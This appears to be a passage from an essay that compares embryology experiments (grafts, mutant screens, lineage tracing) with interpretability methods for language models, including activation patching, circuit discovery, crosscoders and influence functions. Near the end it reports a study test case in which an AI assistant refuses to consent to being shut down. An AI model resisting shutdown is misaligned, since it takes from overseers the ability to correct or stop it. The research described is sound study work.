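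The problem matters most for methods that search for a direction to copy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually does this by gradient descent, adjusting the direction until patching makes the desired answer as probable as possible. This search rewards a large effect whether or not the network normally produces it. On CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole state. The CausalGym paper had already reported that DAS finds effects even in a model with untrained, random weights.

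Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the internal state at the verb of a movie review, halfway through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Copying in the whole state from another input had 10 percent of the effect of changing the whole input, while copying only one learned direction had 86 percent. When they stopped later attention heads from changing where they drew information, 89 percent of the learned direction's effect disappeared, so copying that direction had worked mainly by redirecting attention. Across six small models, copying the whole state had no clear effect at 4,630 places, but copying a direction learned with distributed alignment search (DAS) had a clear effect at 4,300 of them. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state.

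A score above 100 percent is not always meaningful. In 2024 researchers reported that a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8 percent at a point where copying the whole state gives exactly 100. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 percent, but with an uncertainty range from 85 to 137, so the excess could be chance.

They recommend a check in three steps. The first is to measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, both alone and together with another region, since some states matter only in combination. The second is to report the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect, without counting any excess as stronger evidence. The third is not to take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that place if copying the whole state has no effect. The whole state is a sensible reference because nobody trained it to produce an effect.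 It is imperfect because a state copied from one text into another is natural by itself but may never occur in those surroundings.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large model well enough to tell which patches succeed for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and activated only when a patch pushed the activations past their natural limits. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to identify which successful patches depended on them.

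In a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathway, for the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect. On a grammar task, where the model's own signal was stronger, the share ranged from almost zero in GPT-2 to 76 percent in one test of Qwen2.5-7B. These figures measure how readily an optimizer exploits a hidden pathway, but not how often such pathways exist in ordinary models.

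Measuring how far the patched state lies from natural ones failed to catch these cases. On the pronoun task, by two common measures of distance, the patches that worked through planted pathways tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine patches were.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test of neurons later in the network. It forces each of these neurons to stay within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When the pathways drove individual neurons outside their usual range, the test ranked a false success above a genuine one 82 to 100 percent of the time. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it did so 39 to 70 percent of the time in the three larger models, where guessing would give 50 percent.

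They then applied the test to the original, unmodified models. The successes of standard patching and steering methods almost never depended on out-of-range neurons; the highest rate was 0.8 percent. The exception was a version of DAS that they had barred from using the most obvious directions. About 30 percent of that version's successes on the grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low rates for standard methods are reassuring about ordinary patching, at least on simple tasks in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But in models with planted pathways, the same check detected at most 2.6 percent of the cases in which every neuron stayed in range, so it would probably have missed similar pathways in the original models.

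Researchers can also try to prevent the problem. Grant and colleagues trained DAS with an extra penalty that kept patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. Liu and Chen penalized unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task, this cut the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent. But when they also prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, almost all of its remaining successes were still false.

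### How far the newt comparison goes

Newt ectoderm could become skin or nerve, and many different disturbances pushed it towards nerve. A model that has to write "he" or "she" may be similarly close to switching between them, so a vector that changes its answer need not carry any information about gender.

The history of methylene blue suggests inserting unrelated vectors of the same size at the same place as a control. If many of them produce the behaviour, we learn more about the model's readiness to produce it than about the original vector. The early and late lips suggest the opposite control of copying from many different donors and checking whether the answer follows each one. If a patch from a run about Italy makes the model answer "Rome", and a patch from the same place in a run about Peru makes it answer "Lima", the copied values are an instructive cause. Language models suit this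 control well because they have tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

The comparison is weaker for hidden pathways. Even methylene blue produced neural tissue, which ectoderm makes in every normal newt embryo. A patched network, however, may reach its answer through a computation it never performs on real text. Waddington and Needham had a similar worry about the window, but they couldn't trace the route their chemicals took.

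A graft also has lasting effects, so Mangold could never use the same embryo twice, and she lost two thirds of them. A patch affects only one run and leaves the weights unchanged, so researchers can try a thousand vectors on the same network. Embryologists in the 1930s also couldn't measure everything that normally passes from the organizer to the ectoderm and compare methylene blue with it. In a network, copying the whole state provides much of that comparison, and the full check that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend takes at most five patched runs for each pair of prompts.

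## Searching for every part that matters: mutant screens

Roux had to choose a cell to kill and Mangold a piece of tissue to graft, so each could test only a part they already suspected was important. A mutant screen lets biologists find important genes they didn't already suspect. They break many genes at random, keep every mutant with a chosen kind of defect, and only then identify the broken genes.

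Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus planned such a screen in Heidelberg in 1978, when there were few other ways to study the fly embryo's genes. In his Nobel lecture, Wieschaus (1995) recalls that gene cloning was still new and that embryos contained an estimated 10,000 to 50,000 kinds of RNA. Nobody knew how to tell which of them mattered for a particular step. Mutations could also be cleaner than the extracts and dyes that had misled people looking for the newt organizer's signal. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard (2016) point out in *The Heidelberg Screen for Pattern Mutants of Drosophila* that a mutation can remove one component completely and leave the rest of the system intact.

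### How the Heidelberg screen worked

A fly has two copies of most genes, and one working copy is usually enough. Most new mutations therefore have no visible effect until an embryo inherits the broken copy from both parents. The Heidelberg team arranged this as follows:

1. They fed male flies a chemical that damages DNA, at a dose that broke any given gene in about one sperm in 1,000.
2. They started a separate family from each of thousands of the males' offspring, so that relatives carried the same new mutations.
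3. They inbred each family for two generations and then mated brothers and sisters that carried the same mutation. On average, a quarter of the resulting eggs had two broken copies.
4. They collected the eggs that failed to hatch and examined the dead larvae's skin under a microscope.

The skin, or cuticle, was a good choice because it records much of what happened earlier. Belts of tiny hooks on the belly mark the segments, and hairs and sense organs show which way each part faces. Some internal failures are visible too. For example, the larva is twisted if the future mesoderm fails to fold inwards. The cuticle also stays intact for some time after the embryo dies.

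Two people examined each sample together through a shared microscope, using a checklist that included the category "other" because they didn't know what to expect. They kept families whose embryos had specific defects and discarded those whose embryos survived, died but looked normal, or were merely brown, faint or pimply.

The team crossed similar mutants to find out whether they had the same broken gene. If both mutations are in the same gene, an embryo that inherits one from each parent has no working copy of that gene and shows the defect. If the mutations are in different genes, the embryo still has one working copy of each and is usually normal.

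### What the skins revealed

The team bred 26,978 families and kept almost 600 mutants, with mutations in only 120 genes. They and many of their colleagues had worried that development would involve thousands of genes, or that the dead embryos would be too badly damaged to interpret. But Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard estimated that the 120 genes were just 2.5 percent of those a fly needs to survive. Most of the others either play no part in laying out the larva's body or do so without needing precise control over when and where they are active.

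*Mutations affecting segment number and polarity in Drosophila* (1980) reported the first results, which covered 15 genes whose mutations change the pattern of segments. The mutants fell into three classes, which suggested that the embryo organizes its pattern at three scales. The later review lists the genes in each class from the full screens and summarizes what biologists have since learned about their proteins.

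| Class | What is wrong with the larva | Scale | What the genes turned out to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | A large stretch of the body is missing | Whole egg | Transcription factors, in all 5 |
| Pair-rule | Part of every other segment is missing | Two segments | Transcription factors, in all 8 |
| Segment polarity | Part of every segment is missing and another part is duplicated | One segment | Parts of signalling systems between cells, in 4 of 6 |

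The team had grouped the genes by defect and inferred, "without knowledge of their molecular function", that the embryo first marks out large regions, then units of two segments, and then single segments. Grouping could reveal this because a process that depends on several genes fails in a similar way when any one of them breaks. The shape of the defect is also evidence about the process. If a mutant larva is missing part of every other segment, its development must at some point have been organized in pairs of segments, even though a normal larva has hooks on every segment.

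The chemistry later supported this order, because transcription factors do the early patterning in a fly embryo and signals between cells take over once membranes have formed.

The screen also ruled out some ideas. No mutant lacked exactly one segment, although one might expect such mutants if each segment had its own gene. The defects also gave no support to the idea that the egg contains a separate determinant for each organ.

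Grouping genes still involved judgement. The team first put *engrailed* in the pair-rule class because segments fuse in pairs when the gene is broken. They later moved it to another class because its loss also removes the front of the hook belt in every segment.

### Thirty genes in four groups

The Heidelberg screen looked for genes that the embryo itself has to use. Further screens in Tübingen and Princeton looked for genes that the mother uses while making the egg. These screens took an extra generation of breeding, because the mother must have two broken copies of a gene before her embryos show the defect. All her embryos are then abnormal, even if the father is normal.

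Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard report that these searches, together with earlier work on the X chromosome, found about 30 genes that fall into only four groups. Mutations in one group disrupt the axis from back to belly. The other three groups are necessary for different regions, one each for the head and thorax, the abdomen, and the unsegmented tips of the body. The four systems differ greatly in their chemistry, but each starts with a signal in one place and produces a gradient of a transcription factor.

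Genes can do different jobs even when their mutants share a defect. Driever and Nüsslein-Volhard (1988) list three genes that the embryo's head and thorax depend on: *bicoid*, *exuperantia* and *swallow*. Several lines of evidence suggested that only the product of *bicoid* determines the pattern there. The screens had identified all three genes, but finding out which one determined the pattern took other experiments.

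### How many genes were left to find

A screen reaches saturation when it has found nearly every gene it can find. Suppose that mutations strike genes at random, that all genes are equally easy to break, and that each gene gets *m* mutants on average. By chance some genes get none, and their expected share is *e*⁻ᵐ, so

fraction of genes found = 1 − *e*⁻ᵐ

For the Heidelberg screen, *m* was about 600 ÷ 120 = 5. Since *e*⁻⁵ is about 0.007, the formula implies that the screen found 99.3 percent of the genes and missed at most about one.

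However, the screen's results show that some genes are harder to break than others. If all genes were equally easy to break, an average of five mutants per gene would leave only about four genes with exactly one mutant, but 20 had just one. Other genes that were hard to break may have had no mutants at all.

In *A Germline Clone Screen on the X Chromosome Reveals Novel Meiotic Mutants*, Collins, Callicoat and colleagues (2012) show how much one gene can distort the estimate. They combined four screens for genes that help flies sort chromosomes into eggs. The screens had produced 33 mutants in 11 genes, which gives *m* = 3 and a saturation of 95 percent. But 13 of the mutants were in a single gene, and without that gene *m* is 2 and saturation falls to 86.5 percent.

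Repeating the search is a better check than the formula. A second screen of the fly's X chromosome, as large as the Heidelberg screen, found only one more gene. This is strong evidence that the Heidelberg screen had found nearly every gene on that chromosome that its method could detect.

### Genes that a saturated screen still misses

Even a saturated screen misses genes whose loss leaves the skin looking normal. Some of these genes have backups, as in the cases of compensation described earlier. Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard knew of one example at the time, the *Polycomb* group, in which losing one gene causes very subtle defects but losing any two causes dramatic ones. Two of the segmentation genes they found, *gooseberry* and *sloppy-paired*, have near-duplicates beside them on the chromosome. Losing both members of either pair does much more damage than losing one.

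A screen can also miss a gene because the mother supplied enough of its product to last the embryo through the period examined. Other mutants die before they form any skin to examine, or have defects only in internal organs. Later searches for genes missed in these ways found relatively few new ones. One search examined nerves in 13,000 families and found several, and others deleted whole stretches of chromosome and found another 8 to 10 genes that affect the embryo's early shape.

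Early death also hides what a gene does later. If a fly needs the same gene first for its segments and later for its wings, the mutant dies before it can grow a defective wing. Biologists get around this by breaking both copies of the gene in only a patch of cells, so the animal can survive.

To find genes with backups, geneticists can start with an animal that already has a defect. *Modeling congenital disease and inborn errors of development in Drosophila melanogaster* (Moulton and Letsou, 2016) describes modifier screens, which usually start with flies that have a partly working gene and look for second mutations that make the defect better or worse. The reasoning is the same as in the network experiments that removed one set of attention heads before testing the others.

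### Lazebnik's radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought lists of parts had made his colleagues overconfident. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines them studying a radio as they study cells. They sort the components by appearance, break some to see which ones stop the sound, and smash radios to see which pieces end up near each other. He argues that they still couldn't repair one. A radio can fail because an adjustable component is set wrongly, even when no part is missing or broken. According to Lazebnik, biologists lack an exact, quantitative language for describing how the parts of a cell work together.

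The Heidelberg team did better than the imaginary radio repairers because they recorded what kind of damage each mutation caused. A repairer who noted only whether a radio went silent would learn much less than one who noticed that breaking one part removed the low notes and breaking another removed every station but one. The patterns of damage in the mutants were enough for the team to propose an order of events.

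But the objection still applies to the mechanism, because the classes do not show which genes switch one another on, how strongly, or at what concentration. The same parts can work together differently in other insects. *From candidate genes to omics* (Vieira and Nunes-da-Fonseca, 2026) describes how the beetle *Tribolium* also uses several of the fly's pair-rule genes in stripes. In the beetle, three of these genes form a clock-like circuit that makes segments one after another, while the fly lays out most of its segments almost at once. Nobody could distinguish these mechanisms using only a list of the genes they share, so later biologists had to work out the regulatory interactions gene by gene.

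### Reading thousands of genes in every cell

Newer screens use a much larger readout than the skin. Biologists break a chosen gene, separate the embryo into cells or nuclei, and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each, as in the cell atlases described earlier. They can then compare mutant and normal embryos to see which cell types are more or less common in the mutants and which genes changed activity within each type.

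Saunders, Srivatsan and colleagues (2023) did this with whole zebrafish embryos in *Embryo-scale reverse genetics at single-cell resolution*. *Clinical marine biomedicine* reports that the resulting atlas covers more than 3 million cells from 1,812 embryos, with 23 genetic perturbations and 19 time points. Zebrafish also suit the study of backups. Researchers can now cut genes directly in injected embryos without breeding mutants first, which makes it practical to investigate duplicated genes, according to *Insights Into Central Nervous System Glial Cell Formation and Function From Zebrafish*.

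*Single-cell, whole-embryo phenotyping of mammalian developmental disorders* covers 101 mouse embryos, all 13.5 days old, from 22 mutant and 4 normal strains. The researchers measured more than 1.6 million nuclei (about 16,000 per embryo) and looked for changes in 52 cell types or lines of development. Some mutants had changes in dozens of these, others in only a few. Certain changes appeared in more than one mutant, so the researchers suggest that larger studies might break complicated defects down into shared components. Such studies would group mutants by defect, as the Heidelberg screen did, but would identify the defects from gene activity instead of hooks and hairs.

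The mouse and zebrafish studies give up breadth for detail. The Heidelberg team broke genes at random across almost the whole genome, whereas the mouse and zebrafish teams each chose about two dozen perturbations, so their results can't show how many important genes remain unknown.

Grouping by defect also works less well when the same mutation has different effects in different animals. *Highly variable penetrance of abnormal phenotypes in embryonic lethal knockout mice* examined 220 mutant embryos in three dimensions and recorded 2,939 defects in 398 categories. Eleven embryos looked normal, although others with the same mutation had defects. The Heidelberg team had avoided much of this problem by keeping only mutants whose defects were consistent.

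### Automated searches in language models

The nearest equivalent in interpretability is automated circuit discovery, in which a program searches a network for the connections behind a chosen behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 method called ACDC, which starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each connection between two parts, it replaces the value being passed with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's score on the task changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

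Even a small model has many candidates. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP, and each part can use what every earlier part added to the residual stream. That makes 11,611 connections if we count the model's input and output as parts. Each head reads the stream in three ways, and counting those separately gives 32,491. ACDC has to rerun the model for every connection it tests.

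A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

estimated effect = (slope of the score) × (clean value − corrupted value)

The slope is how much the score changes for a tiny change in the value that passes along the connection. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same for larger changes, which can be badly wrong when there is a backup. In the earlier example, the output is the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.9, small changes to *a* change the output by the same amount, so the slope is 1, and the estimated effect of reducing *a* to 0 is also 1. The true effect is only 0.1, because the output falls to the value of *b*, which is 0.9.

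ACDC has a different problem with backups. If *a* and *b* are both 1, it deletes whichever it tests first, because the other is enough. It then keeps the second, because removing it would now matter. The circuit it reports therefore depends on the order of testing, though it still includes one of the two, whereas a search by single removals would miss both.

Other methods use gradient descent to learn which parts a model can do without. One from 2026 does this at several scales, from whole blocks down to single neurons. Barez and colleagues write that such methods usually find smaller circuits, but the results can depend on chance and the settings. Researchers have begun to look for circuits that explain a single prompt, since different prompts may require different computations. A circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, so it may miss parts that handle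 unusual cases.

Testing every part one at a time is easier in a network than in a fly. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, not many more than there were fly families in the Heidelberg screen, and researchers can silence each one without breeding. They also don't need the saturation formula, because they can check their tests against a full list of neurons. There are still far too many combinations of parts to test.

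### A readout as rich as the larval skin

All the removal and attribution methods that Barez and colleagues set out reduce the model's output to a single number, such as the difference between its scores for the right and wrong answers. The researcher also chooses which behaviour to study beforehand. A fly screen run this way might record only what fraction of eggs hatched. It could find most of the genes an embryo needs to hatch, roughly 1,300 by Wieschaus and Nüsslein-Volhard's estimate, but it couldn't distinguish an embryo missing its thorax from one missing half of every other segment.

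The model's output contains far more information than this, with about 50,000 probabilities at every point in a text. To use more of it, researchers could remove one part at a time, record how the predictions change across many kinds of text, and group the parts whose removal has similar effects. An induction head and the earlier head it relies on should fall into the same group, because losing either one stops the copying. Researchers could then learn that the two heads work together before knowing what either does.

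Such a screen would have weaknesses that the fly geneticists would recognize. Parts with backups would seem to do nothing, and a head that serves several circuits might not fit into one group. It is also unclear which texts to use, and the groups might change with the choice. A normal larva always has the same belts of hooks in the same places, so a missing piece stands out, but a collection of texts has no such natural layout.

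Barez and colleagues recommend a modest step in this direction, which is to measure how a removal affects other behaviours besides the one under study:

specificity = (size of the effect on the target behaviour) ÷ (sum of the sizes of the effects on all behaviours tested, including the target)

If removing a head changes the target score by 3 and two other scores by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. This measure can expose a part whose removal does general damage. But it can't reveal an effect on a behaviour that nobody thought to test, and the Heidelberg team learned the most about how flies make segments from defects they hadn't expected.

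## Tracing where parts come from: cell lineages and training data

A mutant screen can show which genes an embryo needs to make muscle, but not which early cells the muscle came from. To find that out, biologists use lineage tracing, in which they record which cells descend from which. Interpretability researchers have two rough counterparts to this. They follow a model's features across checkpoints saved during training, and they trace its behaviour back to particular training examples.

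### From dyed patches to a complete worm

Vogt's dyed agar marked patches of many cells, so his maps couldn't show what became of any one of them. In 1978 David Weisblat and colleagues traced the descendants of a single leech cell by injecting it with an enzyme. The enzyme was too large to leak into neighbouring cells, so only the cell's descendants inherited it, and the researchers could stain them later. But an injected label gets weaker with every division, and each experiment reveals the descendants of only one cell.

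Sydney Brenner chose the worm *C. elegans* in the 1960s partly to get around such limits. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard quote his 1963 proposal, in which he asked for an animal with few enough cells for "exhaustive studies of lineage". The worm is a millimetre long, completes its life cycle in three to four days, and is transparent, so John Sulston and his colleagues could follow its cells without a label. They watched living worms through a microscope and wrote down each division, first in larvae and then in embryos, and completed the lineage in 1983.

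The embryo makes 671 cells, of which 113 die on schedule, leaving 558 at hatching. More divisions and deaths bring the adult hermaphrodite to 959 somatic (non-reproductive) cells. The divisions are nearly the same in every worm, so a biologist can name a cell's ancestors without having watched that particular animal develop. The whole gut descends from one cell of the eight-cell embryo. The lineage of muscle is less tidy, because one of the 81 body-wall muscle cells that the embryo makes comes from a branch that otherwise makes mostly skin and nerve.

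### Barcodes that cells edit as they divide

Nobody could chart a fish's cell lineages this way, because a fish has far too many cells and their lineages vary from one fish to the next. In 2016 Aaron McKenna and colleagues instead used the DNA of zebrafish cells to record their lineages. They added a stretch of DNA with about ten sites that the enzyme Cas9 can cut. Cells repair the cuts imperfectly, which leaves small insertions or deletions. A cell's descendants inherit these edits and acquire more of their own. The researchers can then read this stretch in adult cells and use the shared edits to infer how the cells are related.

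Suppose a barcode has four sites and a cell divides twice, producing four cells. Each letter is a different edit, and a dash means the site is unchanged.

| Cell | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | – | r | – |
| B | p | – | – | s |
| C | – | q | – | – |
| D | – | q | – | – |

A and B share edit p, so they probably inherited it from a parent that C and D did not have. Likewise, C and D share edit q. The tree therefore pairs A with B and C with D. Edits r and s don't help group the cells, because each occurs in only one cell.

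This reasoning assumes that the same edit doesn't arise twice, but sometimes it does. If D also had edit r, sites 1 and 2 would still pair A with B, but site 3 would pair A with D. One common solution is to choose the tree that needs the fewest separate edits. Pairing A with B takes five (p, q and s once each, and r twice), while pairing A with D takes six, so this method still chooses the original tree. Other errors are harder to fix. A large deletion can remove several sites along with the edits they held, and a barcode with no unedited sites left can't record anything more.

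McKenna and colleagues found that most of the cells in an adult zebrafish organ came from relatively few embryonic ancestors.

### Why ancestry is not cause

The worm's regular lineage has two possible explanations. Cells might inherit different instructions when they divide, as Roux believed. Or they might respond to their neighbours, which are the same in every worm. Both would produce the same family tree, so we can't tell which is right even from a complete lineage.

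Biologists killed single cells in the worm with a laser to see whether the development of other cells depended on them. Often the remaining cells developed as usual, but there were exceptions. The vulva, through which the worm lays its eggs, forms from three skin cells that lie beneath a cell called the anchor cell. In 1981 Judith Kimble reported that no vulva forms if the anchor cell is dead, even though the three skin cells have the same ancestors as before. Either of two cells can become the anchor cell, and which one does varies between worms. If a biologist kills one of the two early enough, the other becomes the anchor cell.

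Even the gut, which descends from a single founder cell, depends on a neighbouring cell to form. In 1992 Bob Goldstein separated the cells of four-cell embryos and found that the gut's ancestor cell produced gut only if it had been touching one particular cell.

A lineage does narrow the search for causes. If two sister cells have different fates, the difference must have arisen when their parent divided or afterwards, so biologists know when to look for an uneven division or a signal from a neighbouring cell.

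### What could descend from what in a network

Unlike cells in an embryo, the parts of a neural network don't divide as it trains. Each attention head keeps the same position throughout training, although its function may change, so we can trace its lineage completely but learn almost nothing from it.

A network's weights have an exact history because every update comes from a known batch of training examples. Researchers can therefore look for two kinds of ancestor for a feature: the earlier features it developed from and the examples that pushed the weights towards it.

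### Following features through checkpoints

A straightforward way to follow features through training is to fit a sparse autoencoder to every checkpoint and match up the results. Different autoencoders can recover different features even from a single fixed model, so a feature that seems to disappear may still be in the model but not recovered by the next autoencoder.

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, avoided matching by fitting one autoencoder to the last checkpoint of Pythia-12B, an open model with published checkpoints, and applying it to 24 earlier ones. They used about 26,000 exam questions. Fewer than 3 percent of the concepts activated at any checkpoint in the first 1,000 steps, compared with more than 99 percent at the end. But the autoencoder had learned only the finished model's directions, so it would miss a concept that the model had earlier represented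 in a different direction. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000 the share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points, then rose by 55.9 over the next 10,000 steps. The model may have lost concepts and relearned them, or it may only have changed which directions represented them.

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on several checkpoints together. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the activations that the same text produces at each checkpoint. The crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths, *z*, and uses it to rebuild the activations at every checkpoint *t*:

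*z* = *σ*(*E*₁*h*₁ + *E*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*)

*ĥ*ₜ = *D*ₜ*z* + *c*ₜ

A feature therefore has one strength for each text but a separate direction, a column of *D*ₜ, at each checkpoint. The column's length indicates how far the feature has developed. If the strength is 2 and the column is (0, 0.1) early in training and (2, 0) later, the feature first contributes (0, 0.2) and later (4, 0). It has grown and turned through a right angle, but it is still the same dictionary entry.

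Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and usually lasted for more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, before most of the induction features. This order fits how induction heads work, because they depend on an earlier head that records the previous token. But as with the worm's lineage, the order alone can't show that the earlier features led to the later ones.

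Most features also changed direction so sharply around step 1,000 that their old and new directions were nearly at right angles. The crosscoder counts the two directions as the same feature because they are active on the same texts. Researchers using a crosscoder therefore follow a role even when its direction in the network changes, unlike a biologist, who follows a cell whatever it turns into.

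Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should rarely merge unrelated features, which would make their reconstructions less accurate, or split one feature in two, which would waste space. They did find some splitting among very active features. They also trained separate classifiers on each checkpoint to detect when a feature was active, and these made more errors at checkpoints where the feature's column was shorter. This is good evidence that the column's length tracks something in the model, but not that the late version of a feature developed from the early one.

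*Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), asks when each feature matters for a task. They estimated how much silencing a feature would hurt the model's choice of a singular or plural verb at each checkpoint, then compared the sizes of the effects:

share at checkpoint 2 = |effect at 2| ÷ (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2|)

If a feature has an effect of 1 at the first checkpoint and 3 at the second, the second checkpoint's share is 0.75. In Pythia-1B, many of the important early features detected pieces of words, such as "-ists". Later features detected grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, and the model kept acquiring these after its accuracy levelled off.

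In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, some early features worked in only one language, while later ones worked in several. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as features merging. They found that shared features became more important as some single-language ones faded, but this would also happen if the shared features formed independently and replaced the others. The trend also has exceptions. For French, English, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between languages fell slightly before it rose, and Hindi and Arabic shared less with the other languages even at the end.

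It is also hard to tell when a feature formed, because a model can hold information before its output shows it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's internal state into a score for each token. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at training step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". When the readout from the end of training was applied to the same internal state, "are" scored higher. The early model apparently had information about the plural subject that its own readout couldn't yet use.

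They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. A faster readout closed this gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Someone who used the models' answers to date when the skill appeared would have concluded that some models learned grammar earlier, when they had mainly learned to express it earlier. He and colleagues also had an easier time deciding what to follow, because the readout has one row of weights for each token throughout training, so they did not have to decide which early row became which late one.

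### From a behaviour back to its training examples

Tracing a behaviour to training data begins with a question about removal: how would the model have behaved without this example? Retraining answers it directly, but is far too expensive to repeat for millions of examples. An influence function estimates the answer from a derivative. Give each training example *i* a weight *wᵢ*, normally 1, that multiplies its loss during training, and let *f* be some measurement of the trained model. Then

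influence of example *i* = ∂*f* / ∂*wᵢ*, with all weights at 1

*f* without example *i* ≈ *f* − influence of *i*

A model can be as simple as one number. Fitting it to the data 1, 2 and 6 by least squares gives their average, 3. The influence of the 6 on this number is (6 − 3) ÷ 3 = 1, so the predicted result of removing it is 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5. The estimate is off because it uses a derivative, which describes tiny changes, and removing one of three examples is a big change. With a thousand examples, the predicted and actual changes would differ by only 0.1 percent.

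For a neural network, the classical method calculates the derivative without going back through training. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the formula for the loss on a test example after removing one of *N* training examples:

change in test loss ≈ (1/*N*) × *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*k*

Here *g* is the gradient of the test example's loss, *k* is the gradient of the removed example's loss, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the total loss curves around the trained weights. The derivation assumes that a single best set of weights exists and that training has reached it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that modern networks have many equally good solutions and that training usually stops before reaching any of them. The formula may then be undefined, so researchers replace *H* with an approximation and add a damping term.

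Bae and colleagues compared such estimates with the results of retraining and found that they often disagreed badly. They identified five reasons, three of which accounted for most of the gap. Retraining starts from scratch and can end at a different solution, while the formula covers only changes near the current one. The damping term keeps the estimated weights close to the current ones. And if the original training stopped early, retraining may change the model simply by continuing for longer. They concluded that influence functions instead estimate, fairly accurately, how the current model would change if someone reduced one example's effect while keeping the model's predictions and weights close to what they were.

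*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the largest model, the most influential text they found was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts merely shared words with the test case, such as "continue" and "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. The researchers searched only part of the training data, and they checked their estimates against the narrower question that Bae and colleagues had identified, not against retraining. They expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits.

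### One run or the whole procedure

Biderman and colleagues separate two questions that researchers often confuse. One is how leaving out an example would change the model that training produces on average, across reshufflings of the data. The other is how the example affected one particular model, given the order of its training data. Examples used later in training tend to have more influence, so an example near the end of a run may affect that model a great deal but the average one very little.

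Chance limits how well anyone can predict an individual outcome under the first question. Suppose that retraining without an example gives a loss of 2 half the time and 4 the other half. The best single prediction is 3, which is wrong by 1 every time. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes this uncertainty by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, and calculates the derivative exactly by working backwards through every step of training. When random 1 percent subsets of the data were removed, its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining an image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The correlation was 0.97 for further training of the language model Gemma-2B.

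The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) also reports that calculating the derivative for one model output takes about as much computation as training the model.

Long runs from random weights are harder. In November 2026, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues tested the method in *MathaMAGICal* on small language models learning arithmetic. As they worked backwards through 30,518 training steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over that many steps, even 0.4 percent growth multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, and nearly half the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, which chance could explain. Over 100-step stretches, the median correlations in the larger model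 were between 0.86 and 0.99. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which studied related methods, also found that errors depend on the length of the stretch and the size of the training steps.

Lee and colleagues also found that accurate rankings of training examples from one run were useless for another. When they changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the correlation between rankings was at most 0.09. Patterns among broad types of data did carry over, with worked examples always over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful texts. When they removed worked examples from one stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Part of this effect may come from format, since the test problems were laid out like the worked examples.

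### Which texts make an induction head?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced part of a network, rather than its output, back to the training data. They used an influence function to score training texts by their effect on induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The highest-scoring texts were very repetitive, as one might expect for heads that copy, and included XML, LaTeX and nonsense strings like "AczgAczgAczg".

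They then retrained the models with the original seeds and data order, changing only the selected texts. Removing high-influence texts, up to 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating such texts sped it up. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect. But the heads eventually reached similar strength either way. Even when they blocked learning from 95 percent of the texts during the period when the heads normally form, the heads continued to develop.

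So an induction head can't be traced to a single source, as the worm's gut can be traced to a single founder cell. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads come from the training data as a whole, and that the repetitive texts mainly affect how quickly they form. Temperature similarly affects how quickly a chick embryo develops. Chen and colleagues showed by retraining that the texts have a causal effect on timing, which the influence scores alone could not have shown.

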